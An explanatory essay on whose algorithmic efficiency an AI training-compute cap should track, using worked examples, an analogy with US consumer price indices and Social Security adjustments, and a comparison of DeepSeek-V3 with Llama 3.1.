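# Whose efficiency an AI training cap should track: the leading laboratory's or typical practice

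## How the choice of reference developer changes a training cap

A training cap is a legal upper limit on the amount of computation that a developer may use to train one AI model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The strict caps collected in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

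A fixed cap on training computation loosens as training methods improve, because a developer who stays at the limit gets a better model from the same computation each year. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article in TIME, that governments set a ceiling on training computation and lower it over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. He did not specify whose algorithms they should track.

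Developers differ in how much capability they get from a FLOP, but one cap binds them all. If the cap is based on the most efficient laboratory, it will be low, and everyone else will have to stop well short of the dangerous capabilities it is meant to prevent. If it is based on the ordinary developer, it will be higher, and the most efficient laboratory can legally reach those capabilities. Published work on compute thresholds deals mostly with whether and how often to lower them, and much less with whose methods should determine how fast they fall.

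### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish it from hardware speed. An Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy ten thousand such chips for about a year. A common approximation of a language model's training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

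A training cap limits an input, although the danger lies in what the finished model can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and the draft treaty's co-authors work, explains why in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. But a developer can estimate the FLOP beforehand, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring chips.

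Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per FLOP. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treat one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain more exactly. If an old method uses C FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C / f(C) to reach the same level, the gain is f(C). A method here includes the model's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters, the schedule of learning rates and the split of compute between a larger model and more data. Cheaper chips do not improve algorithmic efficiency. They let more developers afford a given number of FLOP, as Heim and Koessler point out, but do not change how much capability those FLOP yield.

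Effective compute is the FLOP that a fixed base method would have needed to train an equally good model. It equals the FLOP in a run multiplied by the method's efficiency relative to the base, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a method four times as efficient has an effective compute of 4×10²⁵ FLOP. An early version of the idea appears in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which compares training a model with 2018 methods to scaling up 2012 methods until they matched its performance.

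Ho and colleagues built effective compute into a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. In their equation, "effective" size and "effective" data grow exponentially with the calendar year, even where the actual size and data stay the same, so all models published on the same date have the same efficiency. That simplification is reasonable for estimating a historical trend, but it leaves out differences between developers that matter for a cap, since some have far better methods than others on the same date.

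Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain run from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Even at the lowest estimate, a developer who starts with the base method and keeps up with progress could stay within a fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and reach an effective compute of 3×10²⁵ after one year and 9×10²⁵ after two. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the performance effect, in which a given investment buys a better model over time. It pairs this with an access effect, in which a given model gets cheaper to train and more developers can train it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress both as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability on a fixed compute budget.

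Heim and Koessler write that lowering a threshold at the pace of efficiency gains would keep it tied to one level of capability. They regard that pace as an upper limit, because a society that gets better at handling capable models could lower the threshold more slowly, or raise it. They also distinguish thresholds that a regulator revises by hand from thresholds that change automatically under a rule. An efficiency index would change the threshold automatically.

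### From a ceiling to a cap

Let E be the effective-compute ceiling, the level of effective compute below which the law is meant to keep every developer. Let R be the efficiency index, a published number that rises as methods improve. The cap F, in actual FLOP, is then

F = E / R

With a ceiling of 10²⁶ and an index of 4, developers may use 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. When the index doubles, the cap halves.

The index describes the efficiency of some reference population, meaning the developers or methods that the regulator has chosen to measure. A developer with an efficiency of its own, A, who uses the whole cap gets an effective compute of

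A × F = E × (A / R)

A developer exactly as efficient as the index can therefore train up to the ceiling and no further. If the developer's efficiency, A, is larger than the index, R, the ratio A/R is the overshoot, the factor by which the developer can exceed the ceiling while obeying the cap. If A is smaller than R, the same ratio is the shortfall, the fraction of the ceiling that the developer can reach. For example, a shortfall of one quarter means that the law stops the developer at a quarter of the effective compute it was supposed to allow.

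The choice of index doesn't narrow the gap between developers. If one gets six times as much from a FLOP as another, it will have six times the effective compute under any common cap. The index only determines where in that spread the ceiling falls. A regulator who knows the overshoot can therefore cancel it in advance by lowering the ceiling. For example, an index of 3 with a ceiling of 5×10²⁵ gives the same cap as an index of 6 with a ceiling of 10²⁶.

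A twofold overshoot is modest when measured in time. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a twofold overshoot was worth about eight months of progress in methods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson estimated that ten times the training compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.79. At that rate, doubling the compute lifts a model's score from 50% to about 56%, and a sixfold increase lifts it to about 65%. But a benchmark average can hide a jump in a single dangerous skill, and MIRI stresses that nobody knows how many FLOP such a skill requires. Any sensible ceiling would therefore include a safety margin, and overshoot uses up that margin.

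The formula also treats efficiency as one number, but some innovations save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore makes the gain a function of C. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that might save a factor of two when training a model with 10⁵ parameters and a factor of ten at 10¹⁵. A regulator who measured the factor of two in small tests and applied it to runs where the true figure was ten would set the cap five times too high, even for the reference developer. The cap could also be too low if the index were measured on old capabilities, because progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier.

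Developers also improve models after the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, while the estimates of Ho and colleagues exclude them. An index has to include these enhancements or leave them to another rule. MIRI's proposal covers the compute involved with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training.

### Candidates for the reference

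If every developer used the same methods, every index would give the same result. Pilz and colleagues start from roughly that assumption and then drop it. Large investors in compute can hire the strongest researchers, so they tend to find improvements first, and they have become reluctant to share them. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished improvements spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs.

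Mertens and colleagues used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate progress that all developers shared from advantages specific to one developer. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period. Compared with a baseline of small developers, DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient and Microsoft 60.5 times. These are averages over each firm's released models, many of them small, and a firm that trains a small model on carefully chosen data may not have the same advantage in a very large run. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences to compute. Even so, the differences between firms are large enough to make the choice of reference developer important.

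There are three natural candidates for a common index:

- The best published recipe is the most efficient training method that someone has described openly enough for others to reproduce. Any competent laboratory could check the figure.
- Private frontier practice is whatever the most efficient laboratory does, secrets included. It is the only reference that guarantees zero overshoot, and a regulator could learn it only with that laboratory's cooperation or by compulsion.
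- Typical practice is the efficiency of the median developer working with publicly available methods, each developer counting once (one could also weight them by size).

Proposals seldom name a reference developer outright. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous state of the art. This implies that the reference is the best performer, but leaves open whether its method has to be public.

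### Five developers under one ceiling

In this invented example, five developers have efficiencies of 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 relative to the base method. The leader, at 6, has kept its method secret, while the developer at 4 has published its method. The ceiling is 10²⁶ base-method FLOP. The last three columns give the effective compute each developer can reach, as a multiple of that ceiling.

| Developer | Efficiency | Index follows the leader (cap 1.67×10²⁵) | Index follows the published recipe (cap 2.5×10²⁵) | Index follows the median (cap 3.33×10²⁵) |
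|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 6 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Publisher | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Median developer | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Follower | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Last developer | 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If the cap is indexed to the median developer's efficiency, the leader can reach twice the ceiling and the publisher can exceed it by a third. If the cap is indexed to the leader's efficiency, nobody exceeds the ceiling, but four of the five developers stay below it even though that level is legally considered safe, and the least efficient reaches only a sixth of it.

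If exceeding the ceiling would cause a catastrophe, a single developer is enough to cause one, so the largest overshoot matters rather than the average. The loss from shortfall, by contrast, is spread over many developers and their users. MIRI concedes this loss, writing that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table." A low cap is also harder to police, since a run on 1,000 chips is much less conspicuous than one on 100,000. In this example the leader's cap is half the median's, so the difference in visibility would be small, but it would be substantial with a sixtyfold gap between developers.

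How much of its shortfall a developer can close depends on the reference. If the last developer adopts the published method, its efficiency rises from 1 to 4. Under the published-recipe index, it goes from a quarter of the ceiling to the full ceiling. Under the leader's index, it reaches only two thirds, because the remaining difference lies in methods it cannot lawfully obtain. If the median developer and the follower also switch, the median rises to 4, and typical practice and the published recipe give the same cap, under which the leader still overshoots the ceiling by half.

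### A separate cap for each developer

Regulators could also replace the common cap with a separate cap for each developer, equal to the ceiling divided by that developer's efficiency. In the example, the leader would get 1.67×10²⁵ FLOP, the publisher 2.5×10²⁵, the median developer 3.33×10²⁵, the follower 5×10²⁵ and the last developer the full 10²⁶. All five would reach the ceiling exactly, with no overshoot or shortfall.

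Adjusting the cap for each developer's own efficiency amounts to regulating effective compute directly, which Heim and Koessler advise against for now. Experts disagree about which performance test should define effective compute and when in a model's life to apply it, and outsiders may need proprietary information to verify the result. A developer's efficiency with a new method also becomes certain only after the training run, but the cap has to apply before it. A common index raises the same measurement problems, but the regulator faces them only once, for one reference population, and can then hold every developer to a plain count of FLOP.

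Separate caps would require more measurements and give each developer an incentive to appear inefficient. A laboratory that appeared half as efficient as it is would be allowed twice the FLOP. Heim and Koessler describe ways of doing this, such as building models that do badly on the chosen tests while keeping the capabilities that matter. A developer's efficiency may also vary from model to model. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. The safe course would be to rate each developer by its most efficient method, if the regulator could identify it.

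The choice of reference developer also changes incentives. If each developer has its own cap, doubling its efficiency halves its allowance, so a better method saves money but adds no capability. Someone who wants to slow AI development might see that as an advantage, and Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into better training algorithms outright. A common index based on private frontier practice puts the leader in the same position, because the leader's efficiency sets the index. Its discoveries also lower the cap for all its competitors. If the index tracks the median developer instead, the leader keeps the full benefit of its discoveries.

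### Level and rate

The example compares levels of efficiency, measured against a fixed base method. A law might well instead start from a negotiated cap in FLOP, set the index to 1 in that year, and divide the starting cap by the index in later years. The choice of reference population would then affect the cap only through how fast that population's efficiency improves.

Suppose the starting cap is 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP and all five developers triple their efficiency. The leader's efficiency rises from 6 to 18, the median from 3 to 9, and the published recipe's from 4 to 12. Each index rises from 1 to 3, so the cap falls to 8.33×10²⁴ FLOP whichever reference the law uses. As long as the ratios between developers' efficiencies stay constant, the choice of reference doesn't affect how the cap changes.

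The choice of reference developer matters once the efficiency gaps between developers change, and an index based on the median can then, counterintuitively, give a stricter cap than one based on the leader. Suppose the leader's efficiency rises from 6 to 18 while the median rises from 3 to 12, so that ordinary developers are catching up. An index based on the leader cuts the cap to a third of its starting value, 8.33×10²⁴, while one based on the median cuts it to a quarter, 6.25×10²⁴. When the cap depends on efficiency levels, using the leader always gives the lowest figure because nobody is more efficient. When it depends on rates of improvement, the strictest index is based on whichever group improves fastest, which here is the median.

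If the leader's efficiency then rises from 6 to 24 while the median only doubles, from 3 to 6, the leader's index cuts the cap to a quarter and the median's index cuts it to a half. At the start, the leader could reach 1.5 times the ceiling of 10²⁶. Under the median's index it can now reach three times the ceiling, with nothing unusual showing in the index. A regulator can allow for a known gap by choosing a lower starting cap, but a gap that opens later and in private is much harder to allow for. Such a gap could open quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can put a better algorithm straight into their next training run, and that automating AI research could speed up progress further.

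Even if every index is set to 1 at the start, the starting cap already assumes a level of efficiency. MIRI describes its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as a little below the training compute of two near-frontier models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10²⁴ and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10²⁴. MIRI's main argument for the number is caution. But any negotiator who picks a cap by looking at what particular models can do, and how many FLOP they took to train, is using their developers' efficiency as the starting reference. A laboratory with better private methods can then train a more capable model under the cap than the negotiator intended, and an index that tracks only the rate of efficiency gains will preserve that advantage.

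An average can also change when developers join or leave the reference population, even if nobody's methods change. If two newcomers with an efficiency of 1 join the five developers in the example, the median drops from 3 to 2, the cap rises from 3.33×10²⁵ to 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and the leader can reach three times the ceiling instead of twice. The leader's index and the published-recipe index would not change, and a compute-weighted average would change little if the newcomers train only small models.

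## Consumer price indices: whose spending counts

Governments face a similar choice when they adjust payments for inflation. A consumer price index measures how the cost of everyday purchases changes over time. Households buy different things, so a statistics agency has to decide which households' purchases to track and how much weight to give each one.

### How spending weights work

To build the US index, government staff collect prices in 75 urban areas from about 6,000 housing units and 22,000 shops, hospitals and other businesses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The Bureau then averages the price changes, giving each item a weight that reflects its share of the population's spending. In simplified form, if wᵢ is the share of spending that goes to item i, and pᵢ is the item's new price divided by its old price, the index is

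I = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights make a large difference only when prices rise at different rates. In the year to August 2026, US energy prices rose 16.3%, food prices 2.7% and all other prices 2.4%, while the overall index rose 3.4%. These figures imply that energy made up roughly 7% of spending. If a household spent twice that share on energy, its costs would have risen by about 4.4%.

### Two populations, two indices

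The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls the group whose experience an index measures its "target population," the same idea as the reference population of an efficiency index. One of the bureau's two target populations, used for the Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U), covers over 90% of Americans, including professionals, the self-employed, the unemployed and retired people. It leaves out farming families, people in rural areas, the armed forces, and people in institutions such as prisons.

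The Consumer Price Index for Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers (CPI-W) covers about 30% of Americans, all of whom CPI-U also covers. A household counts toward CPI-W if it gets more than half its income from clerical or wage work and at least one member was employed for at least 37 weeks of the past year. The two indices give the same items different weights because the two groups divide their budgets differently.

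From 1913 through 1977, the Bureau tracked only the spending of wage earners and clerical workers. It introduced a broader index in 1978, and its decision to keep both was controversial.

Neither population has consistently higher inflation. In the year to August 2026, CPI-W rose 3.5% and CPI-U rose 3.4%. In the year to January, CPI-W rose 2.2% and CPI-U rose 2.4%, according to the Bureau's figures in *Inflation Consumer Price Index CPI January 2026* (2026). Fuel is a likely reason for the switch, since gasoline prices rose 27.4% in the year to August and working households probably spend more of their budgets on it.

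CPI-U and CPI-W have stayed close over the long run. Both start from 100 in 1982–84, and by August 2026 CPI-U stood at 334.980 and CPI-W at 328.481, a gap of only 2% after more than forty years. The groups they cover shop in much the same market and differ mainly in how much of each item they buy. AI developers, by contrast, can differ in efficiency by a factor of two or more at the same time.

### What the choice does to Social Security

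US law ties Social Security benefits to CPI-W, the wage earners' index. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026), nearly 72 million people will receive a 3.6% increase for 2027. A retired couple with no earnings is outside the CPI-W population, so their spending does not count toward the index that sets their raise. This mismatch probably exists because CPI-W was the only consumer price index the Bureau published when automatic increases began in 1975.

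The formula compares the average CPI-W for July, August and September with the average for the same months of the last year that produced an increase. The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* gives the 2025 average as 317.265. The 2026 average was 328.746, according to ustax.tools' *Social Security COLA 2027*, an unofficial guide to the cost-of-living adjustment (COLA). The increase is therefore

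(328.746 − 317.265) / 317.265 = 3.6%

CPI-U would have given about 3.5%, because its average for July to September rose from 323.9 in 2025 to 335.2 in 2026. The monthly levels in 2025 were 323.05, 323.98 and 324.80, according to YCharts' *US Consumer Price Index*. In 2026 the index was 333.918 in July and 334.980 in August. September's level was about 336.8, based on the 3.7% annual increase reported in KJZZ's *Inflation sizzled in September — and Social Security benefits will get a boost* (2026).

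The 3.6% adjustment raises the average retired worker's monthly benefit from $2,095 to $2,170, according to *Social Security Benefits to Rise 3.6% in 2027, Adding $75 on Average* (2026). A 3.5% adjustment would have raised it to about $2,168, which is about $2 less.

Some critics of CPI-W told KJZZ that it neglects older people's actual expenses, which often include higher health costs. An index built from older households' spending would address that complaint, but it would not always produce a larger raise. Medical prices rose 1.6% in the year to August 2026, less than half the overall rate, so a heavier weight on medical care would by itself have made the increase smaller. Choosing an index because it is rising faster means choosing it for its result, and it may not keep rising faster.

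The opposite complaint is that CPI-W overstates inflation. *SSA Announces 2.8 Percent Social Security COLA for 2026*, from the think tank American Action Forum, makes this case and points to the chained CPI as an alternative. The chained CPI covers the same population as CPI-U but accounts for people switching between goods as prices change. It grows about 0.25 percentage points a year more slowly, which would leave benefits about 5% lower after twenty years. The Social Security Administration estimates that adopting it would close 16% of the program's 75-year funding gap.

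Small differences in yearly rates add up much faster for AI training methods than for price indices. If the leading laboratory's efficiency grew fourfold a year and typical practice grew threefold, the gap between them would widen by a third in one year and by 78% in two. The error from picking the wrong price index would take decades to grow that large, so a legislature would have time to notice it.

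### Counting dollars or counting households

After an agency has chosen a population, it must decide how much each household counts. The standard method weights each good or service by its share of the population's total spending, so a household that spends four times as much as its neighbor has four times the influence on the index. Economists call this plutocratic weighting. Under democratic weighting, the agency would calculate an inflation rate for each household from its own budget and take a simple average, so that every household counted equally.

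In an invented example, one household spends $8,000 a month, 5% on fuel, and another spends $2,000, 15% on fuel. If fuel prices rise by 20% and nothing else changes, costs rise by 1% for the richer household and 3% for the poorer one. Together they spend $700 of their $10,000 on fuel, so the plutocratic index rises by 1.4%. The democratic index rises by 2%, the simple average of 1% and 3%.

If the price of something that richer households favor had risen instead, the plutocratic index would have gone up more. In general,

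plutocratic index − democratic index = Cov(x / x̄, I)

where x is a household's spending, x̄ is average spending, I is the household's own index, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when big spenders tend to have higher inflation. If inflation has nothing to do with how much a household spends, the two methods agree.

Which average is better depends on its use. An economist who wants to know how much of the growth in total consumer spending came from higher prices should weight by dollars, because the total is a sum of dollars. Someone who wants to know how the average household is coping should count households equally.

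### The same two averages for AI developers

An efficiency index based on an average raises the same question. Suppose the five developers in the earlier example use 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% of all training compute, with the most efficient developer using the most. The compute-weighted mean of their efficiencies is

0.40×6 + 0.30×4 + 0.15×3 + 0.10×2 + 0.05×1 = 4.3

and the developer-weighted mean is

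(6 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 3.2

With the same ceiling of 10²⁶, the cap is 2.33×10²⁵ FLOP under the compute-weighted index and 3.13×10²⁵ under the developer-weighted index. The last two columns again show effective compute as a multiple of the ceiling.

| Developer | Efficiency | Share of compute | Compute-weighted index (cap 2.33×10²⁵) | Developer-weighted index (cap 3.13×10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
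| Leader | 6 | 40% | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| Publisher | 4 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| Median developer | 3 | 15% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Follower | 2 | 10% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Last developer | 1 | 5% | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The compute-weighted mean is higher because the more efficient developers also use more compute. That pattern seems likelier in practice, since Pilz and colleagues found that large investors in compute tend to discover improvements first. But if a small laboratory had the best methods and a large, inefficient one used most of the compute, weighting by compute would produce the looser cap.

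Weighting by compute moves the index only part of the way toward the leader. If the other four developers' relative shares stayed the same, the leader would need about 81% of all training compute for the index's overshoot to fall to 10%.

A regulator also has to average the right quantity. If it calculated the cap that would bring each of the five developers exactly to the ceiling and then averaged those caps, the result would be 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP, well above the 3.13×10²⁵ that comes from averaging the efficiencies. Under that higher cap, the leader could reach 2.7 times the ceiling. Most of the difference comes from the least efficient developer, whose own cap is very large. The order of these steps would hardly matter for consumer prices, which differ by a few percent between households.

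A mean at least rises when the leader improves, while a median may not. Suppose the leader's efficiency triples from 6 to 18 and nobody else's changes. The compute-weighted mean rises from 4.3 to 9.1 and the developer-weighted mean from 3.2 to 5.6, but the median stays at 3. The leader could then reach about twice the ceiling under the compute-weighted index, 3.2 times the ceiling under the developer-weighted index, and six times the ceiling under the median.

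### Compensation and containment

A cost-of-living adjustment compensates people, and an average suits that purpose fairly well. A pensioner who buys a lot of heating oil gets too little and one who buys none gets too much, but the government pays out about the right amount overall. Both errors are usually small, and a legislature can correct them later.

The developer-weighted index does something similar for a training cap. If all five developers train at the cap, their effective compute averages exactly 10²⁶, the level of the ceiling, but the leader is 88% above it and the last developer is 69% below it. That might be good enough if the cap were meant to slow the industry as a whole, for example to give workers more time to adjust.

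A cap that tracks average efficiency isn't good enough if its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, because then the largest overshoot matters, not the average one. Unless all developers are equally efficient, such a cap needs an extra margin to bind the most capable developer. This is the most serious flaw in the analogy with consumer prices, and better weights would not fix it.

The regulator could still offset the leader's overshoot by lowering the ceiling, here to 5.3×10²⁵ for a developer-weighted index. But it would need to know that the leader was 1.88 times as efficient as the average, and to keep checking that ratio. Since this requires measuring the leader's efficiency anyway, the average adds little.

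### When the measured can hide

Consumer price indices also depend on information that few people have reason to hide. Shops display their prices, and a household gains nothing by concealing what it pays for bread. But AI laboratories have reasons to conceal their methods, both from competitors and from a regulator that would use its index to lower the cap.

Omitting one laboratory can badly distort an efficiency index, whereas omitting one household hardly affects a national price index. If the leader in the example stays out of the survey, the compute-weighted mean falls from 4.3 to 3.17 and the developer-weighted mean from 3.2 to 2.5. The leader, which is the developer that matters most, could then reach 1.9 times the ceiling under the compute-weighted index and 2.4 times under the developer-weighted one.

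A developer-weighted index has another weakness, because new companies are easier to create than new households. The leader could set up a subsidiary that trains small models with the base method, at an efficiency of 1. The developer-weighted mean would fall from 3.2 to 2.83, and the cap would rise by 13% for everyone. If the subsidiary used only 1% of all compute, the compute-weighted mean would fall only from 4.3 to 4.27. A regulator that counted developers equally would need strict rules about who counts as a separate developer, perhaps including a minimum size.

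### Weights that the cap itself changes

Compute weights are harder to manipulate, but the cap can change them because it directly limits the largest users of compute, who have the largest weights. A price index has some of this problem too, since people buy less of what becomes expensive, but a pension increase tied to the index does not limit how much anyone may spend.

Suppose the five developers each plan one training run, totaling 10²⁶ FLOP. The leader plans 4×10²⁵ and the publisher 3×10²⁵, so the first cap of 2.33×10²⁵ forces both to cut back. The other three are already below it. The efficient developers now use a smaller share of the compute, so the index, a compute-weighted mean, falls from 4.3 to 3.95, and the next cap rises to 2.53×10²⁵. The two large developers expand to the new limit, the index rises slightly, and after a few rounds the cap settles at 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP with an index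 of 4.

The cap has loosened by about 7% even though no one's methods have changed, and the leader can reach 1.5 times the ceiling instead of 1.4. If the three smaller developers then expanded until all five trained at the cap, every developer would have the same weight, so the compute-weighted index would fall to 3.2, the same as the developer-weighted one, and the cap would rise to 3.13×10²⁵.

The regulator could avoid this by fixing the weights at the compute shares from before the law took effect, but those weights would become misleading if a new laboratory overtook the others. Using current weights would cause delays. The chained CPI, for example, needs spending data that arrive late, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a preliminary figure and revises it afterward. Revising a cap would be riskier than revising a price index, because a preliminary cap that was too high might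 already have permitted a dangerous training run.

### Rules for falling or missing figures

Under Social Security's formula, benefits stay the same if CPI-W falls or stays flat, as happened for 2010, 2011 and 2016. The next comparison is with the last year that produced an increase, so benefits don't rise again until prices pass their earlier peak.

A training cap could have the same kind of ratchet, which would let it fall but never rise. If two newcomers with an efficiency of 1 again join the original five, the developer-weighted mean falls from 3.2 to 2.57, and without a ratchet the cap would rise from 3.13×10²⁵ to 3.89×10²⁵ FLOP. With the ratchet, the cap stays fixed until the mean climbs back to 3.2. If all seven developers improve at the same pace, they can each become 24% more efficient before the cap starts to fall again. By then the leader can reach 2.3 times the ceiling, up from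 1.9. The regulator could avoid this pause by comparing only developers that appear in both years' data, so that newcomers affect the index only through their later progress.

Automatic rules also need a fallback for missing data. The Bureau has no CPI figures for October 2025 because its funding lapsed during a government shutdown. Social Security was unaffected because its formula uses only the July, August and September figures. If an efficiency index went unpublished, the old cap would presumably stay in force while methods kept improving, so any developer that could delay the index would benefit. Lowering the cap by a default amount whenever the figure is late would remove the incentive to delay it.

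## The best published recipe: DeepSeek-V3 and later open methods

An index based on the best published recipe requires no survey of developers and no weighting. The regulator has to find that recipe and measure how much compute it saves. Measuring the savings is the hard part, as a comparison of two well-documented models from 2024 shows.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For a model like this, the usual approximation counts only the active parameters, so the training compute was about

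6 × (37×10⁹) × (14.8×10¹²) = 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, about 11.6 times as much compute as DeepSeek used. Almost all of the difference comes from the larger number of parameters used per token, since all 405 billion of Llama's parameters work on every token.

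Both figures leave out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with text length. A fuller formula in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on evaluating scaling studies, would add about 8% to Llama's total. That hardly affects the comparison, but a legal cap would need one fixed counting rule.

DeepSeek tested the two base models, meaning the models before any training to follow instructions, with its own evaluation software:

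| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting varied text (Pile, bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE-High) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| Chinese multi-subject questions (C-Eval) | 72.5 | 90.1 |

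The estimate that DeepSeek's recipe was about twelve times as efficient as Meta's may be too high, which would make a cap based on it too low. If a regulator took Llama 3.1 as the base method and used that figure, a ceiling of 10²⁶ would give a cap of 8.6×10²⁴ FLOP. If the true ratio were 4, the right cap would be 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, almost three times as high.

### Which techniques saved compute

DeepSeek's largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. In most of the model's 61 layers, one "shared expert" processes every token, and a router sends each token to 8 of 256 other experts. The model can store knowledge in all 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only about 5.5% of them.

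Routers tend to overuse a few experts. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, which it lowered when the expert was overloaded and raised when it was underused. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this change raised the HumanEval programming score from 40.2 to 46.3.

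DeepSeek also trained the model to predict one extra token at each position. In another test at the same size, this raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7, while the error on varied text hardly changed (0.658 to 0.657) and the MMLU score fell slightly. The measured gain from this technique would therefore be large in an index based on programming and almost zero in one based on text prediction.

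Two of DeepSeek's best-known engineering techniques, training with 8-bit numbers and overlapping computation with communication between chips, make a run faster and cheaper without reducing the FLOP it uses. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million reflects those savings and leaves out earlier research, so a regulator can't infer algorithmic efficiency from it.

### Why twelvefold is not a clean ratio

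The ratio depends on the test. Llama predicts varied text slightly better, so DeepSeek's advantage on that test is less than a factor of 11.6. Its advantage in mathematics is probably larger, since Meta would have needed even more compute to match DeepSeek's score with Llama's recipe.

Training data explains part of this pattern. DeepSeek increased the share of mathematical and programming text in its training data and covered more languages. Meta's mix was about 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. DeepSeek gives no such breakdown, but the 18-point gap on the Chinese questions is surely due in large part to how much Chinese text each model was trained on. Choosing good data is a legitimate part of a training method, but it can raise efficiency on some subjects at the expense of others.

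Llama 3.1 was also deliberately conservative. Meta chose a standard design over mixture of experts to keep training stable, and it attributed its progress over earlier Llama models mainly to better data and more compute. The comparison therefore shows DeepSeek's lead over one cautious recipe, which may be much larger than its lead over the field.

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is less of a problem here. DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to train V3, but only after the base model was finished, so the scores in the table don't reflect this training. If the regulator compared the finished chat models instead, V3's scores would partly reflect compute spent on R1, which the 3.3×10²⁴ figure leaves out.

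Estimates for individual techniques are much lower than twelvefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites estimates of about 2× for mixture of experts and up to 3× for better data, and calls the data estimate highly uncertain. Even if both applied in full here, together they would explain only about a sixfold saving.

### Open methods since DeepSeek-V3

Later open models show why a regulator can't simply rank released models by score per FLOP. According to *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, Trinity Large used about 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP, with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but used more, about 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Developers often train small models for much longer than is efficient in training compute, because small models are cheaper to run afterward.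 The score per FLOP of such a model understates how good its recipe is.

Open developers have also changed their optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors in each training step. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, which had been the standard for years. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 used a newer optimizer called Muon.

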